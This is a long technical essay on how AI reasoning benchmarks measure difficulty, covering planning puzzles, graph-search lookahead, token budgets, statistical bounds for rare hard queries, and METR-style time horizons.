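|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 98.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 7.7% | 77% | 97.5% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% | 95.0% |
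| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90.3% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 0 | 1.7% | 66% |

Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, and so roughly squares the chance of success. On a graph of success rate against number of disks, a model with 99.9% accuracy per move seems to fail suddenly after nine or ten disks, even though its accuracy per move hasn't changed. Utsho and colleagues use the same formula to explain the sharp drop on Tower of Hanoi, which undercuts their view that sudden failure is a sign of pattern matching.

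However, a constant error rate per move does not fit the Apple results well. On eight disks, the models typically made their first mistake around move 50. At that error rate, a model would solve five disks only about half to two-thirds of the time, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect at that size. It also sometimes got past move 100 with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. Its error rate per move must therefore have been higher on larger puzzles.

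Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found that error rates can rise even when every step is equally simple. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word and asked them to keep a running total as words came in, a task that required no planning. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first word, but within 15 turns there was at least a 50% chance that it had made a mistake. Accuracy fell as the conversation grew longer, and it fell further when the researchers planted wrong totals in the earlier turns. The planted errors did not affect models that reasoned before answering. GPT-5 with reasoning could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one answer, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet.

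### Removing the slips

If slips are the main obstacle, correcting them should allow a model to solve much larger puzzles. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used error correction to solve Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their system uses a separate model call for each move and includes only the information needed for that step. It repeats the call until one answer has k more votes than any other, and it discards responses with warning signs, such as bad formatting.

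Suppose that each vote is right with probability p and that all wrong votes agree, which is the worst case. The correct move then wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.99 and a lead of three votes, about one decision in a million is wrong, and the chance of finishing all 20 disks without an error is about 34%. A lead of four votes raises that chance to about 99%. The system completed the puzzle without a mistake, using relatively small models without long reasoning. These models therefore already had whatever planning ability 20 disks require and needed only a way to catch errors.

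Voting works only if the correct move is the most common answer at every step. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the best strategy for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping and measured their errors at each move. On Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate never exceeded 8% at any one move. On Checker Jumping, it was close to zero at most moves but above 50% at a few once there were 12 or more checkers of each colour. More votes can't help at those few moves because the model keeps making the same wrong choice.

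Checker Jumping with 13 checkers a side takes only 195 moves, but it was harder to execute than a Tower of Hanoi solution 20 times as long. The difficult moves also differed from model to model, which suggests that they are not inherently difficult. o4-mini solved puzzles with 13 checkers a side when it was asked for several moves ahead at the uncertain points and the overlapping predictions were combined. Voting on single moves had failed beyond 11 checkers a side.

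Shojaee and colleagues also gave the models an algorithm, but the models still failed at about the same sizes. For Tower of Hanoi, this is good evidence that finding the method was not the problem. For Checker Jumping, the algorithm was a backtracking search that tries every legal move. A model following it would still have had to search, so we can't tell from that result whether the difficulty was in planning or execution.

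### Output limits

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by the model Claude Opus, argued that the failures came mostly from the design of the experiment. One objection was that long solutions did not fit within the output limit of 64,000 tokens. At about ten tokens per move, a 12-disk solution takes about 41,000 tokens and a 13-disk solution about 82,000. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed the results for more than 12 disks, so the objection held for those sizes.

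The output token limit does not explain the failures at eight or nine disks, where the list of moves takes at most about 5,100 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this in a revised version and argues instead that models choose to stop early. Some models did write that they would not list every move because the answer would be too long. But stopping early would not by itself make the listed moves wrong, and the models in the Apple study typically made a wrong move in the first fifth of an eight-disk solution.

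Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the objection by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, with ten trials at each size. It still failed consistently from about eight disks upward. They concluded that the puzzle's structure, not the length of the output, caused the difficulty. That conclusion is too strong, because the model still had to get all 255 moves for eight disks right, and shorter stages do not correct mistakes. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, mostly because they lost the overall plan and cycled through legal moves without solving the puzzle.

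Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though there were too few trials to give a precise success rate. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are common in training data and that their test was meant to check whether models could carry out the steps. Both points seem right. The programs show that the models knew the method, so not knowing it can't explain their failures, but writing a program is a different task from carrying out the 32,767 moves that 15 disks require.

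A smaller objection concerned Blocks World. The prompt Lawsen quotes asked for the shortest solution, which is NP-hard to find, but the checker accepted any valid solution. The models may therefore have attempted a harder problem than the one they were graded on. The prompt in the revised Apple paper asks only for a sequence of moves.

### River crossings with no solution

Lawsen's most damaging objection was that some of the river-crossing puzzles were impossible. With a boat that holds three, puzzles with more than five pairs have no solution, but the study included them and counted every answer as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues now use only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) avoids the problem by testing only Tower of Hanoi, which has a solution at every size.

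The correction does not remove all the failures. Most of the models failed with three pairs and a boat for two, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically broke a rule by the fourth crossing. This puzzle takes only 11 crossings, and there are at most 2⁷ = 128 ways to place six people and a boat on two banks, so neither the length of the answer nor the token limit can explain these failures. They are the best evidence in the study that the models had trouble with planning or with following the rules.

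The result did not hold for every model. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable puzzles, again with ten trials each. The model had little difficulty when the boat held two, and it reliably solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four. It did worst, and used the most tokens, with four or five pairs and a boat that held three.

The 100-pair puzzle is easy because a boat that holds four allows a simple routine: two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats until everyone is across. Every actor is always with their own agent, so no rule is broken. For n pairs this takes 2n − 3 crossings, or 197 for 100 pairs. With a boat that holds three, two pairs cannot travel together, so the solver has to split pairs up and check who is left on each bank, and many plausible moves do not lead to a solution.

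Counting the possible arrangements would also rank the two puzzles wrongly, since there are 2,048 for five pairs and 2²⁰¹ for 100. With a boat for three, five pairs is the last solvable case, where the boat leaves the least room for error. This is a better explanation of why five pairs are hardest than the one Dellibarda Varela and colleagues suggest, which is that solutions become more plentiful above five. Their own solvability rule implies that there are no solutions above five with this boat.

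### Separating the token budget from difficulty

Later work has not always distinguished these causes. Utsho and colleagues recorded a "collapse" whenever a model did not produce a complete, readable solution within its token budget. They chose a budget large enough for the easier levels and did not raise it for the harder ones, so an answer cut off by the limit counted the same as a failure of reasoning. Almost none of GPT-5 Pro's answers were collapses, compared with nearly half of Kimi K2 Thinking's. Utsho and colleagues conclude that token budgets were not the main obstacle, but they would have had to vary the budget to show this.

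A fixed token limit can create what looks like an effect of difficulty, as with the capped scores on logic-grid puzzles. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tested six models on competition mathematics under different limits. With about 1,000 tokens, all six scored zero on AIME, the hardest set, while one solved 48.6% of the easier MATH-500. With about 4,000 tokens, three still scored zero on AIME.

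Raising the limit shows which failures the limit caused. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) tested two small models on problems from the MATH benchmark, which they attempted from scratch with four different budgets. The table shows the share of problems that each model solved in at least three of four attempts, excluding problems it could solve almost immediately.

| Model | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
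|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3 3B | 0% | 19% | 45% | 79% |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 10–12% | 10–12% | 10–12% | 10–12% |

With the smallest token budget, Ministral looked like the weaker model, but most of its failures disappeared with larger budgets. Raising the budget to as much as 8,192 tokens did not fix Gemma's failures, so the problems were hard for Gemma for reasons other than the small budget.

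Bulut used the same method to examine apparent breakthroughs, points in a chain of reasoning after which a model suddenly becomes likely to succeed. Across 178 combinations of problem and model, Bulut found only one breakthrough where continuing from the earlier reasoning worked better than a fresh attempt with the same total number of tokens. Most of the others came when the rest of the solution began to fit within the remaining token budget.

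Raising the token limit does not always help, even when an answer was cut off. In coding tests with a limit of 32,000 tokens, *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) found that many of the reasoning chains that exceeded the limit had begun to repeat themselves. It therefore also tested stopping the reasoning at a set point and making the model answer. On short tasks, Qwen models got most of the benefit of reasoning from the first few thousand tokens.

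### When a drop with size is a failure on hard instances

To attribute a drop in accuracy to harder instances, a tester has to rule out the other effects of puzzle size. Every instance must have a solution, unless the task includes recognising unsolvable ones. The checker must apply the same requirements that the prompt states. The token budget must be large enough that raising it doesn't change the result, and the tester should report cut-off answers separately from wrong ones.

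The tester must also hold the length of the solution fixed, or measure the error rate per move and work out how much of the drop in accuracy it explains. Comparing the model's accuracy with and without a direct strategy in the prompt shows how much of the remaining difficulty lies in finding a plan. Larger versions of Tower of Hanoi don't need more search, so the fall in accuracy on them is not evidence that models fail on problems that do.

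In the river-crossing tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse with five pairs and a boat for three than with 100 pairs and a boat for four, although the five-pair puzzle has a far shorter solution. If solution length were the cause, the model would have done worse on the 100-pair puzzle, so the need to search is a plausible explanation. Other explanations remain possible because the tests covered only one model, with ten trials per puzzle. For example, the routine for the larger boat may be more familiar from training data. Distinguishing between these explanations would require comparing solver effort with accuracy across many different crossings.

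## Graph search: benchmark hardness, real-world hardness and reliability

In the planning puzzles, a larger puzzle usually meant both a longer answer and a harder search. Testers have more control with graph problems, because they can directly set how much search each generated problem needs. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could find a route from one node of a graph to another. Reasoning models were almost perfect on an established benchmark that needs very little search, but failed on problems that needed a lot. The paper also measured how much search real graphs and proofs would need, a first step towards estimating how often users would encounter these failures.

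### Lookahead

Suppose a graph has the one-way edges 5→3, 5→4, 3→6, 4→1 and 2→3, and the task is to get from node 5 to node 6. The first step can go to either 3 or 4, and the edges from 5 don't show which is right. Node 3 leads to 6 and node 4 leads to 1, so the first step must be to 3. Checking every node one step away, then every node two steps away, and so on is called *breadth-first search*. The *lookahead* of a problem is the number of rounds of this search needed to find the correct next step, which is 2 here.

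The search can stop before it reaches the goal. If node 4 were a dead end and node 3 began a chain of a hundred steps to the goal, two rounds would still be enough, because only the route through 3 would be left. If the start has just one outgoing edge, the lookahead is 1 however far away the goal is, so distance alone is a poor measure of how much search is needed.

The number of *branches*, B, is the number of edges that leave the start. A model that picks one of them at random is right with probability 1/B.

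### Large graphs that need little search

*Can Language Models Solve Graph Problems in Natural Language?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2023) introduced NLGraph, a benchmark of 29,370 graph problems in plain English. Its connectivity task asks whether a path joins two nodes. The generator links each pair of nodes with a fixed probability p, and a "hard" graph is just a larger one, with 26 to 35 nodes instead of 5 to 10. With the best prompting method, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 scored 83% on the hard graphs, where guessing would score 50%.

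Rameshkumar and colleagues gave the same hard graphs to newer models and asked for the full path as well as a yes-or-no answer. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 scored 99% and 96%, compared with 79% for DeepSeek V3 and 75% for GPT-4o.

Those scores look like mastery, but the hard graphs need hardly any search. A problem's lookahead can't exceed the length of the path, and the average shortest path in a random graph with N nodes is about

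(ln N − γ) / ln(pN) + ½,

where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant. Rameshkumar and colleagues take p to be at least 0.3. With 26 nodes, the formula gives 1.805, so the average lookahead is below two rounds. With 35 nodes it gives 1.77. The larger graphs are slightly easier by this measure, because each node has about ten neighbours instead of seven or eight and everything is closer together.

The bound applies only to connected pairs, but Wang and colleagues made half of their pairs unconnected. At p = 0.3, two nodes in a 26-node graph are unconnected only about once in 3,700 cases, nearly always because one has no edges. The benchmark may contain sparser graphs, with some paths longer than the bound suggests. If not, most of its unconnected pairs include a node that never appears in the list of edges, which a model could notice without searching. Wang and colleagues did find signs of such a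 shortcut. On specially built chains and cliques (groups of nodes all linked to one another), accuracy dropped by more than 40%, and they suspect that the models had relied on how often each node appeared in the text.

Random graphs generally have this weakness. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), the source of the lookahead measure, found that random one-way graphs typically have a lookahead of 1 or 2, and that larger values are exponentially rarer. A small network trained on such graphs had low accuracy at a lookahead of 5. An identical network trained on graphs with evenly spread lookaheads was nearly perfect at every value up to 20, the maximum for its input size.

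### DeepRD and the two collapses

Rameshkumar and colleagues built the Deep Reasoning Dataset (DeepRD), with 2,220 examples, to test deeper searches. Lookaheads range from 2 to 800, with 2, 4, 8 or 16 branches and ten examples for each combination. The generator creates a correct path with as many steps as the lookahead, adds false branches of about the same length, and then attaches extra nodes at random.

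Each graph appears in two forms. In the first, the model sees a list of numbered edges and must give the whole path. In the second, called *proof planning*, each edge becomes a rule with invented words, such as "If someone is appddi, then they are moeodf". The model must then give only the next step of a proof.

On path finding, every model's accuracy fell abruptly to zero. R1 and o3-mini stayed accurate at larger lookaheads than the two models without reasoning training, but their accuracy also dropped at lookaheads of around 100 to 200, and at smaller ones when there were more branches. The larger model o3, tested only at lookaheads of 300 and 512, found 10% of the paths when there were two branches and none when there were more.

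On proof planning, the reasoning models began to fail much earlier, at lookaheads between 10 and 64. Their scores did not always fall to zero, but settled at around 50% with two branches and around 25% with four, the same as random guessing. A model can guess the next proof step but not a path of 300 nodes, so a score of 50% on proof planning may reflect no more ability than a score of zero on finding a path. GPT-4o seemed to do best at high lookaheads, where it answered in fewer than ten tokens on average and was probably guessing.

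The earlier collapse is a problem for using lookahead as a measure of difficulty, because both versions describe the same graph and require the same search, and the proof version asks for a shorter answer. Longer text and invented words are plausible reasons for the added difficulty, but the experiment didn't separate their effects.

### Lost edges

A higher lookahead in DeepRD also means a longer path and a larger graph. An example with a lookahead of 800 and 16 branches has more than 12,000 nodes. Rameshkumar and colleagues also tested chains, in which every node leads to one other and the lookahead is always 1, to see how much of the failure came from search. The models did much better on chains than on graphs with two branches, but their accuracy still fell quickly on very long chains. When the prompt listed the edges in the order of the path, all the models were nearly perfect, so long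 chains were difficult because the models had to find the next edge in a shuffled list hundreds of times in a row.

Output limits, which complicated the Tower of Hanoi results, were not the main cause here. The recorded reasons why responses ended show that R1 and o3-mini rarely reached their limits, and both wrote less at the highest lookaheads than at moderate ones. They might still have stopped searching too early.

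The researchers then read R1's reasoning on 40 failed problems with lookaheads of at least 300. In half of them, R1 answered that there was no path, and in the other half it gave a wrong path. Some answers contained more than one kind of error.

| Error in R1's reasoning | "No path" answers (20) | Wrong paths (20) |
|---|---|---|
| Left out a needed edge partway along | 15 | 13 |
| Overlooked an edge leaving the start | 5 | 3 |
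| Used an edge that does not exist | 2 | 16 |

After missing an edge on the correct branch, R1 typically searched the wrong branch without further mistakes and concluded that no path existed. Its plan was sound, but it had misread the graph. Rameshkumar and colleagues attribute the collapse to limited reasoning ability. The reasoning chains and the table suggest, more specifically, that the models could not reliably look up facts over a long search.

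Training can also move the point of collapse a long way, so a collapse at a lookahead of 32 reflects particular models and their training rather than a fixed property of the task. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (Huang, Nickell and colleagues, 2026) trained small models on similar proof-planning problems to name the next step without writing any reasoning. Qwen3-0.6B reached 98% accuracy on lookaheads up to 256 when the training problems became gradually deeper. When it trained on the full range of depths from the start, it stayed at about 45%. The deepest problems had two branches, so 45% is no better than guessing. Progress slowed as training continued, and the fitted curves imply a ceiling that rises with model size, from a lookahead of 51 for a model with 410 million parameters to 235 for one with 2.8 billion.

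### Context length or search?

*Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models Through Graph Algorithm Problems* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) introduces GrAlgoBench, a benchmark of 2,700 problems on graphs taken from real networks, such as city streets and airline routes. On its search tasks, Qwen3-235B-Thinking's most common answer over several attempts was right for 96% of graphs with 31 to 50 nodes, 52% of those with 81 to 120, and 28% of those with 121 to 160. But larger graphs also take more text to describe, so these figures don't separate the effect of a harder search from that of a longer input.

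A second experiment lengthened only the node names in 50 graphs with 80 nodes and 200 edges, which stretched the prompt from 4,000 tokens to 64,000. On the task of finding the three linked nodes with the largest total weight, R1's accuracy fell from 100% to 22% and GPT-oss-120B's from 68% to 10%. A solver would do the same work on every version, so the length of the text must explain this drop. Qwen3-32B's failed answers on search tasks also resemble R1's on DeepRD, with far more errors in carrying out an algorithm (35.3%) than in choosing one (5.5%).

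Tran and Saparov (2026) ran the reverse experiment in *GraphNIAH*, increasing the amount of search while keeping the prompt length constant. Each prompt contains citation records for real papers published since April 2026, mixed with unrelated material up to a limit of 200,000 tokens. In one task, the model must decide whether a chain of citations, followed in either direction, connects two papers. *Question depth* is the number of papers on the route, including both ends. False routes of the same length lead away from each end, so a deeper question requires a deeper search. The table shows the percentage of yes-or-no questions that each model answered correctly.

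| Model | Depth 4 | Depth 8 | Depth 16 | Depth 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not tested | 96% | 58% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94% | 50% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 89% | 68% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 82% | 68% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97% | 100% | 85% | 67% |

Each depth has only 28 to 43 questions, so the margins of error reach 17 percentage points, but the declines for most models are far larger. Prompt length hardly changed with depth, so it can't explain the declines.

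As in the satisfiability tests, scores near 50% hide a tendency to default to one answer. At depth 32, GPT-5.6 Sol was right about all 22 unconnected pairs but only one of the 21 connected ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash showed the opposite tendency and got all 21 connected pairs right but only eight of the 22 unconnected ones.

A model can cut its search short when it is offered a default answer. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 68% on a version with four options, exactly one of them reachable. When Tran and Saparov added a fifth option, that none of the papers was reachable, Luna's score fell to 14% and it wrote about half as much. Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed at 97%.

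In another task, the model has to count the papers reachable from a given one. The size of the connected group matters far more than question depth, because the model has to visit every paper in the group. The table gives the percentage of exact counts.

| Model | 100 papers | 150 | 200 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71% | 25% | 20% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31% | 8% | 0% | 3% |
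| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 52% | 16% | 17% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79% | 55% | 50% | 25% |

Sol's first two figures come from only seven and eight questions. Group size had a weaker and less consistent effect on the yes-or-no task, so a measure that predicts failure on one question about a graph may be nearly useless for another question about the same graph.

All these results come from a low reasoning-effort setting. At that setting, Sol averaged 1,340 tokens per question in the depth experiment, while Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged about 19,400. On a mixture of tasks, the highest setting raised Luna's accuracy from 38% to 48%, with eight times as much output, but did not reliably improve Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy. Tran and Saparov did not run Sol at higher settings, so its scores may understate what it can do.

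They also lengthened the prompt from 200,000 tokens to 922,000 by adding unrelated filler, which left each citation record as short as before. Luna's accuracy hardly changed. Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell from 71% to 60%, which could be chance with only 50 questions at the longest length. Performance did collapse under longer names in GrAlgoBench, but longer names make every relevant fact longer and harder to copy or compare.

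### Lookahead in real graphs and proofs

Rameshkumar and colleagues computed lookaheads in several large real graphs, including ConceptNet, a network of everyday concepts, and a graph of facts from Wikidata. In the Wikidata graph, and in a combined set of 24 other graphs, about 99% of node pairs have a lookahead of 100 or less. Path finding by the reasoning models they tested began to collapse at about that lookahead, so roughly 1% of these node pairs would be too hard for the models.

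Proofs look much harder for models. In NaturalProofs, a collection of mathematical proofs, the median length is 16 lines and the 75th percentile is 32. Models' performance on proof planning collapsed at lookaheads of about 16 to 32, so at face value, a quarter to a half of real proofs would be too hard for them.

That comparison depends on treating the number of lines as lookahead. Rameshkumar and colleagues argue that a powerful formal system allows endless valid but useless deductions at any step, so a wrong branch can be arbitrarily long. This is true of an unguided search. But the meanings of the statements in a real proof help a prover choose what to try next, and DeepRD's invented words give no such help. A 32-line proof may need very little search if most of its lines are routine. Rameshkumar and colleagues also asked models to find a single altered line in real proofs, and accuracy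 dropped sharply with length. It also dropped on unaltered proofs, where the right answer was that there was no error, which suggests that noisy data or false alarms contributed to the drop as well as depth.

The 1% figure for graphs also depends on the assumption that questions are equally likely to be about any pair of nodes. A node has a handful of neighbours and may have millions of distant nodes, so a uniform draw gives mostly distant pairs, while people probably ask more often about close ones. The paper's example of a deep question, how many asteroids were found between one of Jupiter's Trojans and 4239 Goodman, needs 177 steps through a Wikidata graph. But asteroids have catalogue numbers, so subtracting one from the other might answer it without following any links.

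The true share of hard questions could also be above 1%. People may turn to an AI system for connections they can't see themselves, and an investigator tracing payments through shell companies would ask mostly about these. The choice of graphs also affects the estimate, since the combined set gives equal weight to collections as different as program code and biomedical networks. Determining the true share would require a sample of real queries, which the paper doesn't have.

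### The case for average performance

One can reasonably reply that average performance on real workloads is what matters. If a model can answer 99% of queries, a benchmark of extreme cases measures an ability that hardly anyone will use. Training the model for a lookahead of 500 would make the product worse if it reduced performance on everyday questions.

Users also needn't rely on the model to do the search. When GPT-5 mini could write and run code in GrAlgoBench's tests, its accuracy at finding the set of edges with the lowest total weight that connects every node rose from 0% to 100% on graphs with 121 to 160 nodes. *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) suggests that classical graph tasks may be close to saturated when models can call existing program libraries. Without code, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-72B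 fell from 31.7% on graphs with 10 nodes to 0.5% on graphs with 10,000. A program can also quickly check each edge in a path, so users can catch a wrong path before it does any harm.

This argument is strong when the model has the right tools and its answers are easy to check, but weaker for the observed failures. R1 on DeepRD and GPT-5.6 on GraphNIAH often answered that no connection existed, which left nothing to check. A pharmacist who asks whether two drugs interact through some chain of effects would get a confident but mistaken "no". Code doesn't remove every difficulty either. In the benchmark by Wang, Al-Lawati and colleagues, combining four tasks into one lowered scores by about 20 points on average compared with single tasks.

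Even when the average is measured on the real workload, a finite sample can miss rare failures, and the average doesn't show who they will affect.

### How a test can miss a hard tail

Suppose a model always fails on a share q of queries, the *hard tail*, and answers the rest correctly. If queries arrive independently, the chance that none of n queries comes from the tail is (1 − q)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to a random test of 300 items and to a system in use.

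| Share of hard queries | 300 test items include none | 500 queries include at least one | 10,000 queries include at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 99.3% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 39% | almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 97% | 4.9% | 63% |

If 1% of items are hard enough to make the model fail, about one test in twenty would contain none of them, and the model would get a perfect score. Yet someone who asks ten questions a day would almost certainly see a failure within 50 days. If only 0.1% of items are that hard, the test would probably contain none, but a service that handles 10,000 queries a day would fail on about ten of them.

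Most tests would include a few items from a 1% tail, three on average. But the model would still score about 99%, and its few errors would look like occasional slips.

Real queries also come in clusters. If all the hard ones come from a few users, most people will never see a failure, but the system will fail those few so constantly that it is useless to them. The average failure rate is the same as it would be if the hard queries were spread evenly across users.

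### Bounds for each level of hardness

A perfect score on a finite test does not prove that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is f, a model passes n independent items with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for f gives the largest rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

This is the *rule of three*. After 300 correct answers out of 300, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%, so the model could still fail on every query in a 1% tail.

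The bound for the tail is much looser. If the test included three hard items and the model solved all three, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 63% on the failure rate for such items. The approximation 3/n is not useful for a sample this small.

The same reasoning applies to a score of zero. DeepRD has ten examples for each combination of lookahead and branches, so a model that solves none of them could still have an accuracy of up to 26% there. The collapse is convincing because zeros appear in one combination after another. Tran and Saparov give a separate margin of error for each level of difficulty. GPT-5.6 Luna got none of the 128 counting questions in the depth experiment right, so its true accuracy is at most 2.9% by their slightly different method.

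To learn about the tail, a tester has to sample it deliberately. If the tail is 1% of the workload, a random sample would need about 10,000 items to include 100 hard ones. A tester who can recognise hard items, or generate them as DeepRD does, could instead build a test of 300 items from 200 ordinary ones and 100 hard ones.

Suppose a model solves all 300 items. For both bounds to hold with 95% confidence, each needs about 97.5%, which changes the 3 in the rule to 3.7. The failure rate is then at most 1.8% on ordinary items and 3.6% on hard ones. Weighting these bounds by a workload with 1% hard queries gives an overall bound of 1.8%, compared with 1% from a perfect score on a purely random test. The overall bound is looser than the random test's, but the bound on hard queries is far tighter.

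The separate bounds can also be reused for other deployments, since only the weights change. For a workload with 20% hard queries, the same 300 results give a bound of 2.2%.

On GraphNIAH, the weight given to each depth can change which model ranks first. If all four depths are equally common, Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 87% in the yes-or-no results and Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 81%. If 90% of questions have depth 4, 7% have depth 8, 2% have depth 16 and 1% have depth 32, Gemini 3.1 Pro leads by 98% to 97%. The order reverses only because Gemini 3.8 Flash answered one of the 34 questions at depth 4 incorrectly. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered every question at that depth correctly, but by the rule of three its failure rate there could still be as high as about 9%. Testing models for a deployment with mostly easy queries therefore requires a large sample of easy items as well as a deliberate sample of hard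 ones.

Reweighting works only if the tester can measure the hardness of real queries and if test items resemble real queries of the same hardness. For graph problems, the tester can use lookahead to measure hardness if the relevant graph is known. The second condition is doubtful for DeepRD, where models found the same graph, with the same lookahead, much harder when it was written as sentences than as a list of edges. A failure rate measured on one form could be badly wrong for the other, however many items the tester used.

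## Mathematics and software: difficulty without a solver

A program can measure the lookahead of a graph problem by running the search and counting the rounds, but it can't do this for a research question in number theory or a bug in a web server. Researchers who test AI on mathematics and software instead rank problems by how long a skilled person needs to solve them, by tiers that experts assign in advance, or by which models have solved them so far. These methods can rank the same problems quite differently.

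### Difficulty estimated from the models' own results

In the simplest version of item response theory, the method that Sun and colleagues applied to benchmarks, an AI model of ability θ solves a problem of difficulty b with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))).

This version is called the Rasch model. The table gives the probabilities for two hypothetical models and three problems.

| | b = −1 | b = 1 | b = 3 |
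|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, θ = 0 | 73% | 27% | 5% |
| Stronger model, θ = 2 | 95% | 73% | 27% |

The tester has only a record of right and wrong answers, and chooses the model abilities and problem difficulties that make this record most probable. If every model has tried every problem once, this method ranks the problems by how many models failed each one.

The difficulties are computed from models' failures, so using them to conclude that models fail on the hardest problems would be circular. A wrong answer key can also make an easy problem look hard. The grader rejects every correct answer, almost no model scores a point, and the fit ranks the problem among the hardest in the test.

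Testers can avoid part of the circularity by estimating difficulty from one group of models and checking it on another. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) took the results of more than 4,000 models on each of six benchmarks from a public leaderboard. They fitted a Rasch model to each benchmark and sorted its questions by difficulty into ten equal bins. They then tested the Qwen3 models, which were not used in the fit, and accuracy fell consistently from the easiest bin to the hardest. Different models therefore have difficulty with the same questions to a considerable extent, though the check doesn't explain what makes those questions difficult.

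The Rasch model also assumes that one number can describe an AI model's ability, so a model that is better on one problem must be better on all of them. Real models break this rule. The research group Epoch AI uses a related method to combine many benchmarks into a capabilities index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on this index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software benchmarks alone.

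### From human working time to a time horizon

Measuring difficulty by human working time removes the circularity, because that time doesn't depend on which models succeed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses this measure in its best-known chart. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's *time horizon* as the task length, in human expert time, at which the model is predicted to succeed with a given probability.

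*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the version of the test that METR introduced in January 2026. Its 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, belong to 79 families of similar tasks. METR typically had about four engineers attempt each task and took the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks it had no usable measurement, often because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead. Each model attempts each task around eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and a program scores the results.

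METR then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here p(t) is the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which p(t) = 1/2), and β sets how quickly p(t) falls as tasks get longer. Nguyen and Fithian point out that this is a form of item response theory in which the logarithm of human time replaces the fitted difficulty b.

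### Why the 50% and 80% horizons differ

Solving the equation for t gives the horizon at any success rate p, as METR (2026) sets out in a note on its modelling assumptions:

t = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

For 80% success, this is h · (1/4)^(1/β), so the ratio between the two horizons depends only on β. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Those figures give a β of about 0.8, and the curve then gives the rest of the table.

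| Success rate | Length of task for GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 137 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes |
| 95% | 4 minutes |
| 99% | half a minute |

The 99% figure depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve and shouldn't be taken literally. But the table shows that it would be misleading to say GPT-5 "can do two-hour tasks", since it should be expected to succeed nine times in ten only on tasks of up to about nine minutes.

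A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours is closer to nearly always solving some two-hour tasks and nearly always failing others than to having an even chance on each. Nguyen and Fithian looked at repeated runs of the same model on the same task. If METR's curve gave the true probability of success for every task, about 60% of these sets of runs should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Tasks that take humans equally long differ a great deal in difficulty for the model, just as random formulas of equal density do for a solver, so trying again will often not help.

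### Task mix and sparse long tasks

Because such tasks differ, the horizon depends on which ones METR includes. Suppose a model solves 90% of hour-long tasks with clear instructions and 10% of hour-long tasks that require judgment. If there are equal numbers of each, it solves 50% overall, and its horizon is an hour. If four-fifths of the tasks have clear instructions, it solves 74% of the hour-long tasks, and its horizon is longer, although the model is the same.

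Results also depend on how tasks are weighted. METR gives each task in a family of n tasks a weight of 1/√n, so a family of nine similar tasks counts three times as much as a single unrelated task. The family would count nine times as much if every task had equal weight, and the same as the single task if every family had equal weight. All three weightings are defensible, but they describe different workloads.

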